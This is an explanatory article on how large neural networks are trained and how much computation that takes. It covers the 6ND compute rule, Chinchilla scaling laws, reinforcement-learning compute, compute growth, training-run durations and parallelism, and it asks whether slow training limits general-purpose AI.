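# The computational cost of training very large neural networks, and whether training time limits general-purpose AI

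## What happens when a large neural network is trained, and why might training time matter?

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another. Its output depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and training finds useful values for them. The biggest networks today, including those used in chatbots such as ChatGPT, have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. Training one takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey that more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers.

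Figures like these have led some people to doubt that such networks could ever be general-purpose. A person can learn a new card game in an evening, so a machine that needs months and a fortune to learn anything seems a poor candidate for general intelligence. This doubt takes several forms that are easy to confuse, and distinguishing them requires some understanding of what training does.

### One training step

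Language models, the networks that read and write text, process it in chunks called tokens, which average roughly three quarters of an English word. Common words have their own tokens and rare ones are split into pieces, which gives a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, each with its own number. In the first and longest part of training, the model is trained only to predict the next token.

The smallest complete example of the training procedure is probably Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt* (2026), a 200-line program that trains on a list of 32,000 first names. Its tokens are the 26 letters plus a marker for where a name begins or ends, and it has 4,192 parameters. Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, claims that the program contains the full algorithm and that everything else in a commercial model is there for efficiency, so one of its training steps can serve as an example. Suppose the step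 uses the name "emma".

The model receives the opening marker, then "e", then "m", and so on. At each position it outputs 27 probabilities, one for each possible next token. The parameters start as random numbers, so at first each token gets a probability of about 1 in 27.

Next the program measures the error, or loss. At each position the loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0 if the model was certain and right, and about 3.3 if it gave 27 tokens equal probability. If the model was confident and wrong, the loss can be arbitrarily large. The program then averages the losses over the whole name.

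The program then runs backpropagation. It works backwards from the loss through every multiplication and addition that produced it, and calculates each parameter's gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. Karpathy uses the example L = a × b + a, with a = 2 and b = 3, so that L = 8. Raising b by 0.001 raises L by 0.002, so the gradient of b is 2. Raising a by the same amount raises L by 0.004, so the gradient of a is 4, because a appears twice in the formula (3 comes from the product and 1 from the sum). The paths between a parameter and the loss are far longer in a real network, but the gradient is still found by multiplying the rates of change along each path and adding the results.

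Finally, the program adjusts every parameter a little in whichever direction lowers the loss. In the simplest scheme, the new value is the old value minus the gradient times a small number called the learning rate. Karpathy uses a common refinement called Adam, which smooths the gradients over recent steps. The program then repeats the whole process with the next name.

After 1,000 such steps, which take about a minute on a laptop, the loss has fallen from around 3.3 to around 2.37. The probability that the model assigns to the right letter has risen from a bit under 4% to roughly 9%. This modest gain is enough for the program to invent plausible names such as "karia" and "alela".

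Training takes many steps partly because a gradient describes only the area immediately around the current parameter values, so each adjustment has to be small. Each step also uses only a small fraction of the data. Commercial developers train on trillions of tokens and process millions of them per step. Ten trillion tokens in batches of ten million would take a million steps, and each step has to start from the parameters that the previous one produced. 3Blue1Brown's *Neural Networks*, a series of visual lessons, compares training to tuning the dials on a really big machine. For a very large network, the machine would have hundreds of billions of dials, and every step would adjust all of them.

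Specialised chips speed up training because each step is mostly multiplication and addition, and most of those operations can run at the same time. *microgpt* handles one number at a time, whereas a graphics processing unit (GPU) or tensor processing unit (TPU) handles millions in parallel and runs the same mathematics orders of magnitude faster. The number of operations grows with both the parameters and the tokens, so developers of large models spread each step over a cluster of chips.

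### Pre-training, post-training and inference

Training a network on next-token prediction at full scale is called pre-training. It starts with random parameter values, changes all of them, and happens once for each base model. The resulting model can continue a document but does not yet behave like an assistant.

Post-training makes further changes to the parameters of the existing model. In supervised fine-tuning, developers replace the web pages with curated conversations and continue training with the same algorithm, as Karpathy points out. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, a person or another program scores them, and the update makes the successful ones more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes post-training as requiring a moderate amount of computation and a lot of human labour. Developers do it in rounds, testing the model in between,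 and often do more after release.

Inference means running the finished model, which happens every time somebody sends a prompt. Almost a billion people now use these systems in daily life. Inference doesn't change the model's parameters, so telling a chatbot that it did a good job has no effect on them. *Teaching AI to learn*, in the AI magazine Transformer, explains that if a chatbot later seems to remember the user, it is because the surrounding software stored notes in a separate database and can look them up. A model can also pick up a task from instructions or examples in its input without any change to its parameters.

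Training is slow and expensive mainly during pre-training. How much this matters for a new task depends on which of these stages the task requires.

### What "general-purpose" has to mean

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts an AI model or system as general-purpose if it can do many different kinds of task and isn't limited to a single function or field. Current chatbots already meet this definition. Even AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, meets it because people can adapt it to several related jobs. Anyone who thinks that training time rules out general-purpose AI must therefore mean something more demanding. Here the term means AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work, including tasks it was not built for.

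The last clause concerns learning, and the best-known argument for making learning central to intelligence is François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Chollet, an AI researcher, defined a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over some range of tasks, taking into account how hard the tasks are to generalise to, what the system started with and how much experience it had. On this view, skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because with unlimited experience a designer can make a system highly skilled at any number of tasks even if it hardly generalises. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, links this efficiency to training, since an efficient system can adapt to moderate changes in its surroundings without extensive retraining. But the respondent in the dialogue doubts that intelligence as people ordinarily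 understand it reduces to this kind of efficiency, which he calls only a manifestation of intelligence.

Both families of definitions have problems. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims about artificial general intelligence (AGI), finds that definitions based on performance risk being so loose that existing systems easily meet them. Chollet's definition risks being too narrow. He tied it to a set of abstract puzzles, the ARC-AGI benchmarks, and a test built on them may measure only skill at that kind of puzzle.

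### The argument

With those terms in place, the argument against large networks goes like this:

1. General intelligence requires taking up new tasks quickly.
2. Large neural networks acquire their abilities by training.
3. Training is slow and costly.
4. Therefore large neural networks cannot be general-purpose.

The conclusion does not quite follow from the three premises as stated. For it to follow, "by training" must mean *only* by training, and the training that a new task requires must be slow and computationally intensive.

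The word "quickly" is also ambiguous, since it could refer to the number of examples a learner needs, the amount of computation, or the elapsed time. Chollet's definition is about experience, so it supports the premise if "quickly" means "from few examples", whereas complaints about months-long training runs are about elapsed time. These two measures can differ greatly. According to 3Blue1Brown, a person reading nonstop would need over 2,600 years to get through the text on which OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model. By human standards, needing that much text to learn a language is very inefficient, but a training run gets through it in a tiny fraction of that time, so anyone who cares only about elapsed time might call it fast.

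Much of the current worry rests on the claim that networks learn only by training. Transformer almost defines learning as a model updating its weights. Developers freeze the weights on release, so a deployed model cannot learn from its mistakes in that sense. Many researchers see the lack of continual learning (learning on the job and keeping what was learned before) as a major obstacle to general-purpose AI. Whether picking up a task from the prompt should count as learning is partly a matter of definition, but the argument depends only on whether the model can then do the task.

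The best-documented premise, at least for pre-training, is that training is slow and costly. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI, shows that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training 3.5-fold a year. If a new ability required a new frontier training run, the cost of making a model more versatile would be rising steeply.

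### Three versions that need separate answers

The oldest version of the argument is that every new task requires retraining. This was a fair description of normal practice not long ago. In *Introducing Pathways* (2021), Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, complained that engineers often started each new problem from random parameters, which he compared to forgetting how to balance and leap before learning to jump rope. The result was thousands of models for thousands of tasks, with each task taking longer to learn and needing much more data than it should. Dean proposed to fix this with a single neural network that could handle thousands or millions of tasks and use old skills to learn new ones.

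This version of the argument assumes that networks acquire abilities only by training, and that each new task requires a new training run. It would be undermined if a model did useful work on tasks its developers never prepared it for, either with its parameters unchanged or after brief fine-tuning. One success on a task that resembles the training data would prove little, since the task might not be meaningfully new. The argument would gain support if there were large areas of intellectual work where only a new full-scale training run helped, and prompting and fine-tuning did not.

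Training could also be slow because some skills come from trying something, seeing how it turns out and adjusting, and each attempt takes time in the real world. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, gives the example of an AI chef who bakes a hundred soufflés one at a time, refining the technique after each, and needs as long as a human doing the same. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders note that people become chemists or lawyers through 20 to 30 years of this kind of sequential learning. They argue that even if researchers had algorithms as good as human learning by 2043, working AI chemists and lawyers would not arrive until 2073.

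This version of the argument assumes that training is slow because experience must come in sequence and in real time, so training would stay slow even if computation were free. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are open about this assumption; they hold that transformative AGI by 2043 would depend on taking the sequential real-world loop out of training. One test is whether AI systems become skilled at long tasks in much less time than a human apprenticeship takes, for instance by pooling the experience of many copies, practising in simulation or learning from records of other people's work. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also reach a milder conclusion than the argument above, since a delay of 30 years would not make general-purpose AI impossible.

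Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, has examined a related worry, that today's algorithms would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which would take years or decades to collect. Pooling experience from many copies would address this problem more directly than it does the soufflé problem, because the difficulty is the quantity of experience, not its order. Forethought looked for strong bottlenecks of this kind and was sceptical that they would stop progress from accelerating.

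The remaining version of the objection concerns successive models. If each new generation has to start again from random parameters, even good ideas for improvement benefit nobody until another long training run has finished. Tom Davidson discusses this objection in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (March 2025). The "explosion" is a feedback loop in which AI systems take over AI research and each improved system speeds up the next. At the time, training a state-of-the-art system took about three months, and frontier releases were roughly one to two years apart.

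This argument also depends on slow training, here meaning runs that take months, and on the assumption that improvements come only from full runs. It barely relies on the premise about taking up new tasks quickly, because a model could be very versatile while its successor was still months away. The argument is therefore more about the pace of progress than about generality. Shorter runs would weaken it, as would large gains made without a new base model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* offers some evidence of such gains, reporting that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. This shows that models can improve considerably between pre-training runs, but not that developers could stop pre-training new ones.

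Sources disagree on whether developers must retrain a model from scratch to update it. Transformer says that developers who want to add something to a model have to run the training again, on the old material as well as the new. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes developers keeping large models current through continual fine-tuning and access to outside databases, without repeating the full pre-training. Transformer's article also describes ways of adding to a trained model, so its "have to" is too strong for small updates. But it reports that the least demanding of these methods falls short for larger changes in skill.

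## How does the computation grow with the size of the model and the dataset?

How much it matters that a model must be retrained depends on how much arithmetic the training takes. For language models a short formula gives a good estimate. Researchers count the arithmetic in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in a training run. For a model with N parameters that trains on D tokens, it is roughly

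C = 6ND

### Where the six comes from

Nearly all of a language model's parameters are in large grids of numbers called matrices. When a token passes through the model, the chip multiplies each parameter in a matrix by one number and adds the product to a running sum. With two operations per parameter, the forward pass of a model with N parameters takes about 2N operations per token.

The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, because backpropagation does two calculations at every matrix. The first finds how the loss depends on the matrix's parameters, which is used to update them. The second finds how the loss depends on the matrix's inputs, which is used to continue the calculation into earlier layers. Each takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so the backward pass adds 4N operations per token to the forward pass's 2N, for a total of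 6N. Updating the parameters adds little computation per token, because it happens once per step and a step covers millions of tokens.

Chinchilla, a model that Google's laboratory DeepMind described in 2022, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²) = 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The same rule covers fine-tuning, so training Chinchilla on a further 100 million tokens would take 1/14,000 of the original compute.

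The rule comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which states that it leaves out attention, the step in which a language model compares each token with earlier tokens in the input. The computation this step needs per token rises with the length of the input. In a model of standard design, attention increases the total by a fraction equal to the input length divided by 12 times the model's width, which is how many numbers represent each token inside the network. Chinchilla's width is 8,192, so attention adds about 2% for inputs of 2,048 tokens but doubles the total at around 98,000. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), which introduced Chinchilla, checked the rule by counting every operation, including attention, for six models of up to 6.8 billion parameters. The full counts were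 between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND. The rule is therefore fine for training on passages of ordinary length, but it underestimates the computation for very long ones.

For mixture-of-experts models, N should count only the parameters used for each token. Many of these models' layers contain a set of alternative blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token. It was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 671 billion as N would make the result 18 times too high.

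### What the computation buys

The formula for C gives the cost of a run but not how good the resulting model will be. For that, Hoffmann and colleagues proposed a second formula, which predicts the loss at the end of pre-training:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. It is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the penalty for having only N parameters. The third is the penalty for training on only D tokens, and so making a limited number of updates. The constants A and B set the sizes of the two penalties, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

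*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) re-estimated the constants from Hoffmann and colleagues' runs as E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. A loss of 1.82 means that the model gives the right token a probability of about 16%, as a geometric average. Because the exponents are well below 1, returns diminish steeply. Ten times the parameters reduces the size penalty only to about 45% of what it was and doesn't change the data penalty.

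Researchers mostly don't know why the exponents have these values. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) claim to have the first theory that predicts the data exponent for modern language models without adjustable constants. It uses two measurable properties of text: how fast the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them, and how fast the next token becomes more predictable as the model sees more context. They tested the theory on two fairly small datasets, one of them a collection of simple stories, so it does not yet explain frontier training runs.

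### Bigger models or more data?

For a fixed amount of computation C, a developer can train a large model on few tokens or a small one on many. The split that gives the lowest loss is called compute-optimal, and researchers have revised their estimates of it.

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. They concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is the training compute, so most extra compute should go into making the model larger. Hoffmann and colleagues took this to mean that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times the data. Developers followed this advice with GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, which had 280 billion. Both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

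Hoffmann and colleagues then trained over 400 models, with up to 16 billion parameters and up to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best split of compute between model size and data in three ways. First, they trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and noted which had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets, varied the model size within each, and found the size with the lowest loss. Third, they fitted the loss formula to all the runs. They estimated that the best model size grows as compute to the power of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 respectively, so parameters and tokens should grow about equally. The resulting rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter.

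Chinchilla tested this. It used about the same compute as Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%. The loss formula, with the corrected constants, attributes the gain to Gopher's shortage of data. Gopher's size penalty is 0.05 and its data penalty is 0.13, while both are 0.08 for Chinchilla. The predicted loss falls only from 2.00 to 1.97, though the MMLU score rose by nearly eight points, so it is hard to judge what a model can do from its loss.

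Why had Kaplan and colleagues got such a different answer? Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which developers usually lower over the course of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for all run lengths, which made short runs look worse than they should have. A recent survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), gives a similar explanation, that the early result extrapolated from unfinished training. But this seems to be a minor part of it. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the old result and then removed its suspected flaws one at a time, over more than 900 runs. On one of their two datasets the exponent moved like this:

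| Change to the set-up | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Reproduction of Kaplan and colleagues | 0.84 |
| Count the computation in the model's last layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to the length of the run | 0.57 |
| Tune batch size, learning rate and optimizer for each model size, with no decay | 0.50 |

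The learning-rate schedule that Hoffmann and colleagues suspected accounts for 0.03 of the 0.34 gap, and the final step reached their answer without any decay. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) attributes most of the discrepancy to Kaplan and colleagues leaving out the embedding parameters, which convert tokens into lists of numbers, while working at small scale. These parameters make up a large share of a small model and a negligible share of a big one, so leaving them out bends the trend. The two explanations overlap, since both concern parts of the network that matter mainly in small models, and both papers support Chinchilla.

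Chinchilla's third method also contained an error. Besiroglu and colleagues, at Epoch AI, had no access to the original data, so they recovered 240 of the runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart. They found that the method's published fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas DeepMind had used 20. The fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of summing them, and rounding one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 added to the error. The published margins of error were so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed the cause of the early stop, and the corrected fit gives about 20 tokens per parameter, which agrees with the other two methods.

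Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) also checked the ratio of 20 in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*. They found that the Chinchilla paper's parameter counts differed by up to 15.2% from those implied by its descriptions of the models, but recalculating with either set of counts made no meaningful difference to the ratio.

The best ratio isn't always 20, though. Besiroglu and colleagues mention work by the Chinese company DeepSeek in which better data lowered it. *Skaling*, a paper from Meta by Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), raises a more serious challenge. The Chinchilla formula adds the two penalties, which assumes that the benefit of more data doesn't depend on the size of the model. Videau and colleagues found that it does, and that growing both together helps more than the formula predicts. The formula is accurate for balanced models and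 off by several percent for very unbalanced ones. Raising the sum of the two penalties to a fitted power cut the prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 3 in most tests. At the scale of frontier models, the best ratios under the two formulas differ by as much as a hundredfold, and the new formula followed the measured trend better. Their largest runs had 25 billion parameters, so both frontier ratios are extrapolations.

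### Ten times the size, a hundred times the compute

If D = 20N, then C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N². Compute grows with the square of the model size, because a model with ten times the parameters does ten times the work on each token and also needs ten times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues' own projections show the pattern:

| Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
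| 10 billion | 205 billion | 1.2 × 10²² |
| 67 billion | 1.5 trillion | 5.8 × 10²³ |
| 1 trillion | 21 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |
| 10 trillion | 216 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁸ |

The hundredfold increase in computation shrinks each of the two penalties in the loss formula by a factor of only a little over two. The calculation does not include the number of tasks the model can do, however. Training a model of a given size on a trillion tokens takes the same amount of computation whether it learns both to translate and to write code or only to translate.

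### Why developers train past the optimum

*Agentic Large Language Models* stresses that the compute-optimal split is optimal only for the loss at a given training budget. A developer also has to run the model after training, which takes about 2N FLOP for every token it reads or writes. A smaller model needs less computation per token, so it can be worth training one for much longer than the rule of thumb recommends, a practice researchers call over-training.

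Suppose DeepMind had wanted a model half the size of Chinchilla with the same loss. According to the corrected formula, this 35-billion-parameter model would need about 3.6 trillion training tokens, or 104 per parameter. Training it would take 30% more compute, an extra 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP. But in use it would need 70 billion fewer FLOP per token, so its total compute, including training, would fall below Chinchilla's after about 2.5 trillion tokens, which is not a lot for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

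The saving has a limit. By the same calculation, a model a quarter of Chinchilla's size would need about 29 trillion tokens and five times the training compute, because the size penalty uses up most of the allowance and the data penalty has to become tiny. These figures are rough, since Videau and colleagues found the formula least reliable for unbalanced models like these. Over-training also weakens the link between size and compute, because a developer can use far more compute to train a new model without making it any bigger.

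### Reinforcement learning

All of the above concerns pre-training. In reinforcement learning the model has to write its own training material, which changes the sum. Generating an attempt costs 2N per token, and learning from it costs the usual 6N, so the total is about 8N per token if the developer uses every attempt. For a model of Chinchilla's size, a million attempts of 10,000 tokens each would take 5.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about 1% of its pre-training. A hundred million attempts would take about as much as the pre-training itself. (How much a model learns from each attempt is a separate matter, and much less favourable.)

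The returns also follow a different curve. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits the model's pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed, with an S-shaped function of the compute C:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling the pass rate approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B controls how sharply the curve rises. With B = 1, ten times C_mid gives 91% of the possible gain, and a hundred times gives 99%. Beyond that point, more compute brings almost no improvement, and further progress depends on raising A.

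Comparing two methods with little compute mainly shows which one improves faster, but the other may have a higher performance ceiling. The paper reports methods that look better at small scale and turn out worse at large scale. Its stated aim is to make such reversals predictable from small runs, as the Chinchilla work did for pre-training, though it describes the field as currently more art than science. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) addresses how best to use a fixed amount of compute for sampling attempts. Neither line of work has yet produced a rule as widely used as 20 tokens per parameter.

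### How fast training compute is growing

Epoch AI reports, in a dashboard last updated in November 2026, that the compute used to train frontier models grows fivefold a year, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. At that rate, compute doubles every 5.2 months, and it has increased about 10,000-fold since 2020. For AI models in general, Epoch AI finds growth of 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly from higher spending and partly from better hardware. Longer training runs have also contributed. If developers split the fivefold growth equally between parameters and tokens, each would grow about 2.2-fold a year.

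The largest known training run, for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 850 times as much as Chinchilla's. Under the 20-to-1 rule, that would be enough to train a model with 2 trillion parameters on 41 trillion tokens. However, Grok 4's training also included extensive reinforcement learning, and nobody outside xAI knows how much of the total went to it.

A 2025 model still holds the record for known training compute, but this is only weak evidence of a slowdown, because developers of the leading closed models of 2026 have not disclosed their training compute. On trend, the true record should have passed 10²⁷ FLOP by now, and it may well have. Even for 2023, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) had compute figures for only 44 of the 70 notable models.

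Epoch AI believes that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, used less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had turned its attention to scaling up post-training. Earlier GPT models had each used about a hundred times as much compute as the one before. If GPT-5 had followed that pattern, it would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training, or 30 million years on an ordinary laptop, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* GPT-4.5 had been a disappointment. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI considered it worse at coding than a smaller model from its competitor Anthropic.

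Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 covers only the final training run. Epoch thinks GPT-5 probably used more in total when experiments are included. It also expected OpenAI's next flagship to use more compute than GPT-4.5, once the company had worked out how to scale post-training productively.

### Algorithmic progress

FLOP counts also don't measure algorithmic progress, the improvements that let developers reach the same performance with less computation. Chinchilla is an example. By the corrected formula, a model with 46 billion parameters trained on 0.9 trillion tokens would match Gopher's loss with about half of Gopher's compute, only by changing the balance between parameters and training tokens.

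Overall, the compute needed for a given performance falls about threefold a year by one estimate, sixfold by another, and 16-fold to 60-fold by a third. Compute itself is growing fivefold a year, so the combined effect would be equivalent to increasing compute 15-fold a year with unchanged algorithms by the lowest estimate, and 300-fold by the highest.

Much of the disagreement is about which measure of performance to hold fixed. The threefold figure is for reaching a given loss on ordinary text. Estimates based on tests of skill tend to be higher, since developers can raise scores in mathematics or coding with carefully chosen data and post-training that do little to improve the prediction of ordinary text. If an estimate counts only pre-training compute, it also leaves out the work that went into those additions, so the gain appears to have required no extra work.

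The range of 16 to 60 describes how fast the compute needed for an ability falls after a leading model first reaches it. Unlike the leader, later developers know that the goal is attainable, can copy published methods, and can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, whose own training isn't counted in the small model's total. The rate also depends on the level of ability chosen. Epoch AI's figures for a related quantity, the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance, show declines of 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the level.

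Scale complicates all of these estimates, because an improvement may save a large fraction of the compute in a small run and hardly any in a big one. Porian and colleagues' corrections, which included shortening the warm-up and tuning the batch size and learning rate, lowered the loss considerably in their smallest runs but only marginally in their largest, which were still more than 10,000 times smaller than Chinchilla's. A single annual rate therefore can't describe both small and large runs. The low estimates are probably the better guide for a developer trying to build the best model yet, while the high ones fit a developer who wants to reproduce last year's best model cheaply.

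## How long does a training run take, and can more chips shorten it?

Once a developer knows how many FLOP a run needs, its length depends on how fast the chips can work through them:

time = training compute / (number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilization)

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can perform per second, and utilization is the average share of that peak that the run achieves. *MLSYS·IM* (Reddi, 2026) uses this formula to model machine-learning systems and accounts for many small delays, such as those from slow chips and software overheads, in the utilization.

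Meta published enough about its model Llama 3.1 405B, in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), to work the formula through. The model has 405 billion parameters and took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pre-training on up to 16,384 H100s, a GPU made by Nvidia. An H100 peaks at about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and Meta's utilization was around 40%. This gives

3.8 × 10²⁵ / (16,384 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.40) = 5.9 million seconds

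or 68 days. The real run must have taken longer, because Meta used only 8,192 chips for one stage and lost some time to interruptions.

A utilization of 40% is normal. For much of the remaining time, the chips are waiting for data from memory or from other chips. ByteDance reached 55% on 12,288 GPUs with a model of 175 billion parameters, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). Some time also goes to arithmetic that the 6ND rule leaves out. For example, Muon, a popular optimizer for large models, does extra matrix calculations at every update. *Dion3* (2026) estimates that these calculations take 2% of the training time in a setup based on the model Kimi K2 and 17% in another.

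*Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists chip-hours for several open models. The compute figures for the three smaller models below come from the 6ND rule, and the training times come from dividing chip-hours by the number of chips and converting to days.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Chips | Chip-hours | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 16,384 H100 | 27 million | 68 |
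| Apertus-70B | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 4,096 H200 | 6 million | 61 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2,048 H800 | 2.8 million | 57 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1,024 H100 | 1.4 million | 56 |

The largest of these runs used about 32 times as much compute as the smallest and took only a fifth longer. Four models are a small sample, but the pattern is plausible because developers who want more compute mostly add chips. The 56-day figure for Olmo is also on the high side, since *Olmo 3* (2025) counts all the time elapsed from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished model. About nine of those days went to post-training, part of which took longer because the cluster was unstable.

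*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes DeepSeek's newer flagship, a Pro model that uses 49 billion parameters per token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which comes to 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If each chip worked as fast as in the V3 run, training would take 8.2 million chip-hours, or 168 days on V3's cluster and 56 days on a cluster three times the size.

### Dividing the work

The length of a training run is the number of steps multiplied by the time per step. More chips can shorten each step by dividing its arithmetic into smaller parts, or reduce the number of steps by processing more data in each one, but both approaches have limits.

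Developers have to divide a large model between chips anyway, because it doesn't fit on one. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. There are four main ways to divide the work:

| Method | What it divides | What the chips must exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | The batch. Each group of chips has a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the tokens | The gradients of all parameters, once per step |
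| Tensor parallelism | Each matrix. Every chip holds a piece of it | Partial results, several times in every layer |
| Pipeline parallelism | The stack of layers. Each chip holds a few of them | The numbers that represent each token, wherever it passes from one chip's layers to the next |
| Expert parallelism | The experts of a mixture-of-experts model | The numbers that represent each token, on the way to its expert and onwards |

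In data parallelism, the groups finish a step by adding up their gradients and giving every group the total, an operation known as an all-reduce. Reddi gives its duration as

T = 2 × (n − 1)/n × M/B + 2(n − 1)α

where n is the number of participants, M the amount of data each one holds, B the speed of its link and α the delay per message. The first term can never exceed 2M/B, so adding participants hardly increases the data each one has to send. The second term keeps growing with n, but α is only a few millionths of a second.

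Meta's largest configuration had 128 copies of the model, each spread over 128 chips. Each chip handled the gradients of about 3.2 billion parameters, or 13 gigabytes at four bytes per parameter. Over a link of 50 gigabytes per second, the first term comes to half a second, while a whole step took about six seconds. Much of the exchange can also happen while the chips are still calculating.

Pipeline parallelism sends much less data, but it leaves chips idle. The last chips in the pipeline have nothing to do until the first tokens reach them, and the first ones have to wait for the gradients to come back. Developers reduce the waiting by cutting the batch into small pieces that follow each other through the pipeline. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, give the idle share for p stages and m pieces as

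(p − 1) / (p − 1 + m)

With 16 stages and 16 pieces, the chips would be idle 48% of the time. If each chip instead holds eight small, separate groups of layers, so that every piece passes through the pipeline eight times, the idle share falls to about 10%, but the chips must communicate more. Newer schedules can almost eliminate idle time by postponing the calculations that no other chip is waiting for.

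Developers combine these methods because each has different requirements. Meta kept tensor parallelism within servers of eight chips, where links are fastest, and used data parallelism between the most distant chips because it tolerates delays best. For very large clusters, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph find that increasing all forms of parallelism together is most efficient.

Meta made training 1.86 times as fast by doubling its chips from 8,192 to 16,384 while keeping the number of tokens per step the same. The speedup was less than double because the speed of each chip fell from 430 to 400 trillion FLOP per second.

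### Critical batch size

The other way to use more chips is to increase the batch size, the number of tokens per step. The gradient from a batch is a noisy estimate of the gradient over all the training text, and averaging over more tokens reduces the noise. While the estimate is poor, doubling the batch size lets the optimizer take steps twice as large, so the run needs half as many. Beyond a certain point, called the critical batch size, the estimate is already good and more tokens hardly improve it.

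Sam McCandlish and colleagues published the original analysis in 2018. As Erdil and Schneider-Joseph summarise it, one step with batch size b reduces the loss by

ΔL = ΔL_max / (1 + b_crit/b)

where ΔL_max is the reduction from an infinitely large batch and b_crit is the critical batch size. If b_crit stayed the same throughout a run, the formula would imply the following:

| Batch size | Steps, relative to the minimum | Total computation, relative to the minimum |
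|---|---|---|
| One tenth of critical | 11 | 1.1 |
| Critical | 2 | 2 |
| Ten times critical | 1.1 | 11 |

If a developer training at the critical batch size uses ten times as many chips to make the batch ten times larger, the run finishes 1.8 times as fast and uses 5.5 times as much computation. No number of chips could make it more than twice as fast this way, because the remaining updates still have to happen one after another.

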